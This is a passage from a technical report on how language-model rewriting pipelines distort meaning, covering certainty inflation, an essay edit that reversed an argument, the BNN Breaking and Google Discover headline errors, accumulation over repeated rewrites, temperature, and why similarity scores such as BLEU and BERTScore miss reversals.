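The tendency to strengthen claims remained when the researchers compared rewrites of similar length, which suggests that the models weren't dropping hedges only to shorten sentences. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between whether a model endorsed a claim when asked about it and whether it strengthened that claim in a rewrite.

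Two other explanations are possible, though neither has been confirmed for paraphrasing. Science journalists often leave out the caveats of the original research, and a model trained on many of their articles may do the same. Developers also train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and earlier work on question answering found that this training makes confident phrasing more common.

The style of the output gives some support to the first. In the news task, Claude Haiku and Gemini often began with phrases like "Researchers have" and chose strong verbs like "discovered". Gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find" and their verbs, which probably helps explain its lower rate. This is a problem for anyone who runs a pipeline to get new wording, because a model can preserve certainty partly by rewriting less.

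The tilt toward greater certainty also appeared in longer texts. In an experiment with 500 academic abstracts, the five models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In whole radiology reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the claims. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they have not validated the method for long texts as thoroughly as for shorter ones. The method compares each claim with its match in the rewrite, so claims that the model left out do not count as distorted.

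A rate per claim also understates the risk per document. Suppose that an abstract makes five claims and each has an independent 20% chance of a change in certainty. The chance that at least one changes is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

so about two abstracts in three would contain such a change.

### The comparison with human journalists

The same judge also compared the scientific findings with human journalists' sentences about them. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of these pairs, and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news-style rewrites.

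Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison. Unlike the models, the journalists wrote whole stories for their own readers, followed their editors' aims, and may have had more information than the one sentence. The way the pairs were selected probably matters too. The researchers used only pairs that scored high for matching information, which excluded news sentences that strayed far from the finding. They did not filter the models' rewrites this way, so the human figure may be too low for a fair comparison. Earlier studies estimated that people exaggerate around 30% of scientific findings in the media.

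The comparison suggests that the models did more than reproduce the average pattern in science news, but it does not show that a journalist given the same sentence and instruction would change the sentence's certainty in only 24% of cases.

### Larger and newer models

Several of the five main models are small and cheap, which makes them a natural choice for a pipeline that handles thousands of texts a day. To see whether larger models do better, the team ran two of the tasks on more models from three of the families. In this table, "Stronger" is the share of all rewrites that sounded more certain than the source.

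| Model | News style: any change | Radiology paraphrase: any change | News style: stronger | Radiology paraphrase: stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 25.8% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 11.1% | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 29.1% | 49.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 27.0% | 40.1% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
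| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 24.3% | 48.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% | 49.9% | 15.5% |

Larger models did better in some cases. The Claude models improved steadily with size on news rewriting, but they also differ in version number, so newer training may explain some of the improvement. On radiology sentences, the three Claude models scored almost the same. The largest GPT model did no better than the smallest on news and worse than the middle one on both tasks. The middle model, gpt-5.4-mini, was also the judge, which could have biased the scores toward its own writing. A different type of estimator ranked the GPT models in the same order, so such bias is probably not the main reason it did well.

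The direction of the errors can also change. When gpt-5.4 wrote in news style, it strengthened 15.1% of the findings and weakened 31.0%. Checking only for exaggeration would miss about two thirds of these certainty errors.

These rates apply only to the models in the table, not to later ones. An operator who changes models can repeat the measurement on a sample of the pipeline's texts. About 400 sentences are enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, if the judge is reliable on that kind of text.

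### What instructions achieve

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: keep the meaning, do not add unsupported content, and do not change the certainty of the original. On the scientific findings, using all three lowered the average distortion rate across the five main models from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

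Only the instruction about certainty did much to reduce the share of paraphrases that were more certain than the source. The first two instructions lowered it from 26.7% to 24.6%, and the third, about certainty, lowered it to 19.4%. By then, 20.7% of paraphrases were less certain than the source, so the remaining errors were split almost evenly between too much certainty and too little.

Knowing that exaggerations and understatements balance out overall is of little use to someone reading a single text. If one article exaggerates the risk of a medicine and another plays it down, the average may be right, but both articles mislead. The version that understates the risk can be the more dangerous one, as with the food label about nuts.

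The instructions take almost no effort to add and are worth using, especially for news-style text, where they helped most. They do not replace checking the rewrite against the source. The researchers suggest giving the model examples of rewrites that preserve certainty, or generating several candidates and rejecting those that change it, but they tested neither idea.

### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

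A language model asked only to tidy a text can still change what the text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare the models' edits with the students' own revisions.

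They gave the drafts and the experts' comments to three models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model, and asked for five kinds of edit:

- a general revision to improve the whole essay
- minimal edits that make only necessary corrections
- grammar edits that fix surface errors without changing the content
- completion of an unfinished essay
- expansion of the existing ideas

In one essay, a student argued that the country should wait. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the passage in at least four places:

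| Student's draft | Grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The two sides swap places |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | The conclusion sounds more certain |
| the transition would cause "lingering tension" | the tension would last until production costs fall | A new claim about when it ends |
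| no condition | "until we can implement them efficiently" | An objection becomes a temporary delay |

The first change is the most serious. Write B for the weight of the benefits and D for the weight of the drawbacks. The student says that B is not greater than D:

B ≤ D

The edit says that D is not greater than B:

D ≤ B

The model used good synonyms, "benefits" for "perks" and "drawbacks" for "cons", but swapped their positions in the sentence. The student's sentence and the rewrite can both be true only if the two sides weigh exactly the same, which is not what the student was arguing.

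The edited sentence no longer makes sense as an argument. It says that America is not ready because the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which would be a reason to go ahead. A careful reader might notice the error, but someone skimming hundreds of edits would probably miss it because the grammar is correct and every word fits the topic.

The new claim about production costs may have come from the expert's comments or another part of the essay, but adding it is not a grammar correction. The researchers chose this passage as one of three illustrations, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

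In another of the three, the model merged separate claims. A student listed four objections to self-driving cars: they would not eliminate accidents, people would have to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the cars could not handle every decision. Gpt-5-mini's general revision replaced these with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs "rigorous development and regulation". The student had not mentioned regulation in that paragraph. The student also wrote that supporters "argue" that the cars reduce accidents, whereas in the revision the vehicles themselves "promise" to do so. The revision still favours the cars, as the student did, but readers no longer learn what the opponents think.

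A general revision gives a model more freedom than a grammar edit, but so does asking it to make an article more captivating, as the NewsGuard analyst did.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes across all the essays by converting each draft into an embedding and plotting the results in two dimensions. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions, while the models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Completion and expansion had the largest effect, but even the minimal and grammar edits produced shifts the researchers found concerning. GPT-5-mini moved the essays the furthest and Claude Haiku the least.

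These distances are weaker evidence of changed meaning than they look, because embeddings also respond to wording and style. In general revisions, the models changed the wording more than the students did. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476 and many of gpt-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% in these revisions, which made personal essays sound formal. Some of the movement on the plot must reflect this change of style. The researchers got similar results with other embedding models, but those respond to wording too.

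General revisions also changed the emotional tone, using 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, while the students usually changed each category by less than 5%. Word counts cannot show whom the new words describe, but in a rewritten news story, a few extra negative words about a named person could change the reader's opinion of them.

### BNN Breaking and the wrong broadcaster

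On 11 October 2023, MSN carried the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" above a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish radio presenter who had nothing to do with the trial. The story stayed on the default homepage of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland for hours, according to The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024).

The story came from BNN Breaking, a news site based in Hong Kong. Former staff told the newspaper that they had uploaded other outlets' articles to an AI tool that paraphrased them for BNN to publish. One employee said the Fanning story began as one of these paraphrases. The original article did not name the accused man, because a court order prohibited it. The newspaper concluded that the software had "presumably" matched the words "prominent Irish broadcaster" with a stock photograph of one.

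The text itself may well have been faithful to its source. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster and Fanning's employer, reports that BNN's article said the man's identity was "withheld due to legal restrictions". A program that compared only the two texts could have found nothing wrong with that sentence, but the photograph wrongly identified the man as Fanning. A pipeline that adds pictures, captions or bylines has to check them against the source too, and the safest picture for a story about an unnamed person is one with no people in it.

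BNN's tool also caused harm by assigning staff names to stories at random. A freelance journalist in India received an angry email about the Fanning article, which carried her name. She said the software had generated the article.

At first, BNN employees read the paraphrases for errors, and unchecked stories appeared under a general byline. Then output grew to hundreds and sometimes thousands of stories a day, far more than the staff could read. The founder told one employee to concentrate on stories with many readers, such as those that MSN republished. This was a sensible use of limited time, and it should have covered the Fanning story if the rule was already in force. The New York Times also found additions of a kind that language models are prone to make. One BNN story included an invented panellist at a literature festival, and a lawyer complained that another contained invented quotations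 from him.

BNN deleted the Fanning story after a day and stopped publishing in April 2024. Microsoft said it had ended its licensing agreement with the site.

Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation. In January 2024, the High Court in Dublin allowed him to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong (The Irish Times, 2024). The judge postponed a decision on Microsoft's American parent company because he had seen no evidence that it had published the article. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary argued that it was only an intermediary, a company that passes on other people's content. No later ruling or settlement appears to be public.

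In April 2026, the Irish barrister Michael O'Doherty told a seminar that nobody could be certain how AI affects defamation cases until the higher courts publish decisions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate for AI challenges, DSBA hears*. He thinks a platform that generates text may have less protection than one that hosts text from others. MSN could argue that it only republished another company's story, but an operator that runs its own paraphrasing software may not be able to argue this.

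### Google's headlines for several stories at once

Google Discover is a feed of articles that Google selects for each user of its smartphone app. It showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" above an article from the technology magazine PCMag that reported the opposite, according to *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). In this report's terms, the headline is a reversal of the story's main point.

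Google replied that such headlines are meant only as titles for "trending topics". According to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), when several outlets cover a story, Google's software writes one title based on all their articles. The card in the feed shows this title with a picture from one outlet, and tapping the picture opens that outlet's article. Small icons and a label such as "+11" indicate other sources.

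The reply explains how the headline came about but does not make it accurate. A reader sees one headline, one picture and one link, and will reasonably assume they belong together. CJR adds that many of these titles link to only one story. 9to5Google points out that readers must tap "See more" to see the notice that AI generated the text.

Writing one headline for several articles can also introduce errors. Suppose one article says a council has banned electric scooters and another says it has reversed a parking ban. A program that combines them could produce "Council reverses scooter ban", which is false even though every word comes from the articles. Google has not explained how the drone headline arose, so this is only one possible explanation. If the pipeline displays a headline above a particular article, that article has to support it, so comparing the headline with the whole group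 of articles is not enough.

Shortening a headline can also change its claim. The Decoder reported that during an earlier test of the feature, Discover put "Steam Machine price revealed" above an Ars Technica article whose own headline warned readers not to expect it to be priced like a games console. Another original headline said that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a German retailer. Discover shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", omitting the German retailer and the fact that the comparison was about sales, so readers could easily think it meant the AMD card was faster.

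Google introduced AI previews of trending topics in the United States, South Korea and India in October 2025 (*New AI-powered features help you connect with web content*, 2025). By January 2026, Google described the AI headlines as a permanent feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". Satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy, because a reader who believes a false headline and never opens the article has no reason to be dissatisfied.

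Google has also tried rewriting individual headlines in its search results. "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", from The Verge, became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". The new version omits Microsoft and the fact that the change was a rebranding. Google told CJR that a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article page, that the experiment was small, and that it had no plans to roll the feature out. The software worked from a single article, so combining several sources cannot explain the result.

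## What happens when rewrites are rewritten again

Crawlers can collect published rewrites just as they collect other web pages, and another pipeline can then reword them again. MSN's Brandon Hunter obituary may have been reworded more than once in this way. Repeated rewriting also happens within a single company, for example when one program simplifies an article, a second translates it and a third writes a headline from the translation. Each program receives only the latest version, so it processes any earlier mistake as part of the source.

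### Why comparing neighbouring versions is not enough

An operator can compare each rewrite with the version just before it or with the first source. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, call these stepwise and cumulative comparison. The results can differ widely. Suppose that an article makes 20 claims and that every rewrite changes one claim that was still correct:

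| Rewrite | Claims that match the previous version | Claims that match the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |

If each rewrite makes a different 5% of the original claims wrong, half the claims are wrong after ten rewrites. A check that required a 90% match with the previous version would still accept every rewrite. If the errors instead fell on claims at random, about 60% (0.95^10) of the claims would still be correct, because some errors would hit claims that were already wrong.

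Certainty works in a similar way. If δ is the change in certainty at each rewrite, the total change after n rewrites is

c(last rewrite) − c(first source) = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

When a text is rewritten repeatedly, changes in meaning add up if they go in the same direction and cancel out if they go in opposite directions. A reviewer might accept a change from "may have caused" to "probably caused", and later one from "probably caused" to "caused", but would probably reject a direct change from "may have caused" to "caused". The risk of repeated rewriting therefore depends on whether errors keep accumulating or mostly stop after the first rewrite, and experiments have found both.

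### The lorry driver who became a small car

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used language models to translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain, the model Llama 3.1 8B translated a sentence from a news story through Thai:

| Round | Main character | What happens | The money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a lorry driver | his load of slabs falls off on a bend and writes off a passing car | he gets a fine; the car was worth £50,000 |
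| 2 | a lorry driver | one stone slab falls off and damages a passing car | he gets a fine; the car was worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | a bus | a large rock comes off the bus and cars swerve off the road | the bus gets a $50,000 fine |
| 50 | a bus | a large rock hits the bus as it changes lanes, and there is an explosion | the bus gets $50,000 in compensation |
| 100 | a small car | a large rock collides with the car, and there is an explosion | the car gets $50,000 in compensation |

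The changes in the first two rounds are modest. The wrecked car becomes a damaged one, and its exact value becomes a maximum. By round 10, the car's value has become the amount of the fine, in a different currency. By round 50, the party at fault has become the victim. The figure 50,000 appears in every version through round 100, so a check that compared only the digits would have accepted them all.

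Beyond this single example, the average losses were also large. Mohamed and his co-authors took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). A model then judged whether the original text supported each claim in each version. Dropped claims did not lower the score, so the results may understate the total loss.

The intermediate language mattered a great deal. On the news texts, Llama's factuality score fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French, and the score of Mistral 7B, another small model, fell more than five times as fast. German and Dutch did nearly as well as French, while Chinese and Vietnamese fell in between. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this was because the models had seen less training text in the languages that did worse, but those languages also differ more from English, and the experiment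 can't separate the two explanations.

Adding more languages to a translation chain that already included Thai made little difference. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random, the score fell about as fast through French and Thai together as through Thai alone. After ten rounds through French and Thai, the original supported only 6.3% of the claims in the output, compared with 5.4% when Chinese and German were added. By round 100 both figures were about 4%, so nearly all the drop came in the first ten rounds, though each round with four intermediate languages contains five translations.

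### Repeated rephrasing in English

The lorry example involved translation, and a pipeline that only rephrases English text may behave differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested rephrasing separately, on just 30 news documents. They told the models to rephrase each text while preserving all of its meaning, and again ran the process for 100 rounds.

The wording quickly moved away from the original, as it should in a paraphrase. Factuality declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by round 100. Llama preserved the facts best. Chains that alternated between Llama and Mistral preserved them less well than either model alone, and adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, increased the loss, although it had slightly slowed the loss in the translation chains. With 30 documents, such differences between combinations are only suggestive, but the decline shows that factual errors can also accumulate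 when text is rephrased within one language.

All these models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Larger models might do better. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 19 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026, on editing rather than paraphrasing. For instance, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original document, so the researchers could measure the total damage after any number of steps.

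| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 out of 100 when the researchers extended the chain to 100 edits. These tasks required large changes to the structure of a document, so the results can't be used to predict how much content would be lost in paraphrasing a news story. However, they suggest that using a larger model won't be enough to prevent losses over a long chain of edits.

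A short test can mislead, as the last two rows of the table show. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. An operator who expects a text to be rewritten five times should therefore test five rewrites.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional large errors, each causing a loss of at least 10 points in one pair of edits. The damage rarely came in equal steps, as it does in the 20-claim example. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but made it inaccurate. A check for missing text or a sudden drop in length would therefore catch more of the weaker models' errors than of the stronger ones'.

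### Why some chains settle into a cycle

Other experiments seem to contradict this picture of steady decline. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each new version usually resembled the one two steps earlier. For example, a model might change "begin" to "start" and then change it back. The researchers had expected the wording to become more and more varied.

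They measured this with edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical. If d is this distance, Tᵢ is the version after i paraphrases and M is the number of rounds, their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), for i from 3 to M

On a scale where 1 means a perfect two-step cycle, with every rewrite matching the one two steps earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The pattern persisted when four models took turns rewriting, and when each prompt was picked at random from a set of four.

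Cycles are easy to explain under greedy decoding, where a program always chooses the most probable next token. The same input then nearly always gives the same output, so once a version of the text recurs, the versions that followed it repeat too. Geng and colleagues found that chains of rewrites made this way usually began repeating within a few steps.

Most systems use sampling, which means they choose tokens partly at random, and this lets a chain escape from a cycle. When Geng's team ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds with sampling, about two thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. A new sentence may still be faithful, but in one chain, Llama 3.1 8B expanded the five-word sentence "We begin with a prologue" to 36 words in 50 rounds. In the final version, the prologue provided background information and a solid foundation for a logical and coherent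 story. None of this was in the source, although the prompt had told the model to preserve the original meaning. Given the same sentence, Qwen2.5 7B only alternated between "begin" and "start".

A text that has stopped changing may still differ in meaning from the source. Wang and colleagues compared each version with the original using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For most models, similarity dropped at the first paraphrase and then stayed roughly level, which suggests that most of the loss of meaning happens in the first rewrite.

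The paper's own example shows what this score can miss. In the source, a short text praising Australia, goods from all over the world "are made right here on our shores". In the first paraphrase, they are merely "available" in Australia, and no later version restores the claim that they are made there. Another claim changes more gradually. Australia is "the best country in the world" in the source, "often regarded as" the best in the third paraphrase, and "one of the best" in the fifth, after which this claim hardly changes. The chain has stabilized with one claim weakened and the other misstated.

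A second experiment shows that repeated rewriting can remove most of a text's details while its embedding similarity to the original stays fairly high. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) put an invented 195-word news article about library repairs through a chain of 100 rewrites by Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran the chain 100 times. On average, only 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 rewrites. The name of the city always survived, but the hedges, quotations and percentages mostly disappeared. The embedding similarity to the original was still about 0.78.

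The model was instructed to pass on "the important parts", so this was closer to repeated summarising than to paraphrasing, and the text shrank to about 50 words. A paraphrasing chain should lose fewer details. Even so, a similarity score that stays level is weak evidence that the facts have been preserved, which may be why the results of Wang and Mohamed seem to conflict. Their studies also differed in text length and chain length, so the measure may not be the only reason.

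At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to prepare the text for a human reader. This recovered almost none of the missing details, because the model no longer had access to them. In a separate test, people rated text from the end of the chains as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts after reading it. Readers are therefore unlikely to notice that a text has been through a long chain.

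### Tone across many rewrites

Repeated rewriting can also change how a text sounds. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 starting texts. In some chains, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, while in others they could continue it or take inspiration from it.

To find out whether different texts ended up alike, the researchers fitted a straight line to the values of a property, such as toxicity, before and after the chain:

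value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If the slope s is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain, and if s is 0, all the texts end at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain would move every text toward the value I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. For example, if I = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the attractor is 0.2. Texts approach the attractor faster when s is closer to 0.

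Toxicity, here meaning rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest pull and quickly fell to almost zero. The balance of positive and negative language stayed mostly the same when the task was to rephrase. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. The pull was stronger when the models had more freedom, which is another reason to use a narrow instruction.

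Removing rude language from a news story can remove its most important fact. If a mayor resigns after insulting a colleague, a rewrite that says they "exchanged criticism" hides the reason for the resignation and implies that the colleague was also to blame. A pipeline should either copy quoted insults exactly or mark the omission.

### Certainty after five rewrites

A single rewrite often makes a claim sound more certain than its source. To test whether repeated rewriting makes this worse, Belem and colleagues had each of their five main models paraphrase its own output up to five times. They compared every version with the original sentence.

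For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then stayed about level. For radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising, for example from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five with Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain stayed flat for all the models, so it did not offset this increase.

The rise from 20% to 40% is still smaller than a simple calculation would predict. If every paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence, and no sentence ever returned to its original certainty, 67% would be stronger after five. To reach 40%, each of the four later paraphrases needs to affect only about 7% of the sentences that are still unchanged:

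1 − 0.80 × 0.93^4 ≈ 0.40

The first paraphrase thus did more damage than any later one, but the later ones together doubled the total.

The radiology sentences contained 4.84 expressions of certainty or uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence with several hedges can lose them one at a time, which might explain the slower build-up, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

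Repeated rewriting can lower certainty as well as raise it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and put each through 100 successive rewrites. All ten ended near 4.4 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10, so the tentative versions had become more certain and the confident ones less so. This fits the radiology result if heavily hedged sentences start below the level that a model tends toward. However, the experiment covered only one topic and one model, and its prompt allowed cutting.

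### Why a low temperature helps with some errors and not others

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If zᵢ is the score that the model gives to token i, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, and greedy decoding is the extreme case.

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 news documents between English and French at five temperatures. With the temperature near zero, factuality dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1.0, the highest setting they tried, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. One story was about fines that UEFA, European football's governing body, imposed after the booing of the English and Irish national anthems. At the lowest temperature, the booing remained in the story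 after 100 rounds. At 0.75, the anthems themselves were described as "offensive", and at 1.0 the story referred only to unspecified incidents.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. In single rewrites, greedy decoding changed the certainty of 9 to 20% more texts than sampling did, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

The two results are compatible if the errors have different causes. Suppose a source says that a chemical "may cause" headaches, and a model is choosing the word after "the chemical":

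| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "causes" | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| "may" | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| a word that makes the sentence nonsense | 1% | 0.02% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature almost eliminates the rare word choices that could start a chain of changes from a lorry to a small car. But it also makes the model choose "causes" more often, because that was already its most likely choice. The numbers are invented, and neither team tested this explanation. The experiments also used different tasks and models, so their results may conflict for other reasons.

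A low temperature is still a sensible default for a pipeline that has to preserve names, numbers and events. But it cannot correct an error that the model is likely to make, and a chain of rewrites that soon stops changing may be repeating an early mistake. At any temperature, the operator needs to check separately that the rewrites preserve how certain the original claims were.

### Rewrite from the first source

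The simplest protection is to keep the original and make every new version from it. Suppose a publisher needs a summary, a simplified version, a translation and two headlines, and each rewrite damages 5% of the claims that are still correct. Each version made from the original has about 95% of its claims right, but if the publisher makes each one from the version before, the fifth has only about 77% right.

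Some jobs need several steps, such as simplifying a text before translating it. The operator should then compare the final version with the original before publishing. Comparing each version with the one before it helps find the step that introduced an error, but the operator should not rely on this to judge whether the text is good enough.

Each rewrite should link to a stored copy of the original source, because web pages change and disappear. The pipeline should also recognise its own published texts, so that its crawler does not collect them as new sources.

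The original source of a copied news story may be hard to find. The operator can follow links and credits back towards the original reporting and compare publication times. If the earliest version they can find is on a site that rewords other people's stories, it may already contain errors, and comparing later versions with it won't reveal them. It is safer to find another source for the story or leave the story out.

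## How similarity scores work and why they miss reversals

The cheapest way to compare thousands of rewrites with their sources is a similarity score, a number that should be high when two texts mean the same. A similarity gate then accepts every rewrite whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. This works only if faithful rewrites score higher than false ones. Take an invented source sentence and two rewrites:

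- **Source:** "The minister denied the report."
- **Reversal:** "The minister confirmed the report."
- **Faithful rewrite:** "According to the minister, the story was false."

If a score ranks the reversal above the faithful rewrite, any threshold low enough to accept the faithful rewrite also accepts the reversal.

Researchers developed the common scores for other jobs:

| Score | What it compares | Original purpose |
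|---|---|---|
| BLEU (2002) | words and short word sequences | comparing translation systems |
| ROUGE (2004) | words and short word sequences | evaluating summaries |
| BERTScore (2019) | embeddings of single tokens | evaluating translations and image captions |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | one embedding per text | finding and grouping related texts |
| BLEURT (2020) | both texts, through a model trained on human ratings | evaluating generated text |

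In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) looked up how such scores were first tested. The inventors of BLEU and ROUGE compared each system's average score with human judgments. An average can be right even when many individual scores are wrong, but a gate has to judge one rewrite at a time.

### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

The simplest score is the Jaccard coefficient from duplicate detection, applied to single words instead of shingles. The source and the reversal share "the", "minister" and "report" out of five distinct words, which gives 3/5 = 0.60. The source and the faithful rewrite share only "the" and "minister" out of nine, so the faithful rewrite scores much lower, at 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

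BLEU and ROUGE count n-grams, sequences of n words. If m is the number of n-grams that the two texts share, then

BLEU precision = m / number of n-grams in the rewrite

ROUGE recall = m / number of n-grams in the source

BLEU falls when a rewrite adds words, and ROUGE falls when it leaves words out. BLEU usually combines sequences of one to four words in a geometric mean and includes a penalty for very short texts. With only single words and pairs, the reversal scores √(4/5 × 2/4) ≈ 0.63 and the faithful rewrite scores √(3/8 × 1/7) ≈ 0.23. Their ROUGE scores for single words are 0.80 and 0.60.

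Neither score takes into account what words mean, so replacing "denied" with "rejected", a good synonym, would give the same scores as replacing it with "confirmed". Swapping roles lowers the scores even less. "The landlord sued the tenant" has the same words as "The tenant sued the landlord" and shares three of its four word pairs.

This did little harm in BLEU's original job, scoring machine translation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.97 between BLEU's scores and human judgments for 16 systems that translated German into English. But *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of −0.11 with human ratings when BLEU compared individual paraphrases of tweets with their sources. Part of the reason is that translation scoring compares a machine translation with a human one. A paraphrasing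 pipeline has no such reference text and has to use the source, so an unchanged copy gets a perfect score.

### Matching tokens: BERTScore

BERTScore was designed to give credit for good synonyms. In the BERTScore paper's example, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU, which counts exact matches, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead uses a language model to give each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text.

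If xᵢ are the embeddings of the source's tokens and yⱼ those of the rewrite's tokens, all scaled to length 1, the formulas are

R = average over all xᵢ of the highest xᵢ · yⱼ

P = average over all yⱼ of the highest xᵢ · yⱼ

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall (R) falls when part of the source has no good match in the rewrite. Precision (P) falls when part of the rewrite has no good match in the source. F combines the two. These measures are different from the recall and precision of an error check.

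Suppose that in the minister's reversal the four unchanged tokens match at 0.98, and "denied" matches "confirmed" at 0.85. Then

R = P = F = (4 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 5 ≈ 0.95

These similarities are invented, but the average works the same way with any values. Even if "denied" matched nothing, the score would still be 0.78. One false word lowers the score less in a longer text. With the same single change in a sentence of 25 tokens, the score would be about 0.97 instead of 0.95.

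An optional setting gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is −log(p), where p is the share of sentences that contain it. If "not" occurs in one sentence in ten and a surname in one in a thousand, their weights are 2.3 and 6.9, so a missing "not" counts a third as much as a missing surname. This may help with names, but it gives too little weight to negation.

Raw BERTScores also fall within a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences contain tokens that match fairly well. To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues rescale them with the average score b of randomly paired sentences:

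rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.85, for instance, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.67. Rescaling keeps the rewrites in the same order, so it doesn't fix a gate that ranks a reversal first. But it does change what a threshold of 0.9 means, so an operator who takes a threshold from another project needs to know whether that project rescaled its scores.

### One embedding per text

A sentence embedding represents the whole text at once. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

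cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The program has to embed each text only once, which makes the method fast enough for very large collections.

*Sentence-BERT* (2019) made this approach much more accurate by training a model on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. On seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the larger BERT version reached an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, compared with 0.55 for averaging the token embeddings of the original BERT model.

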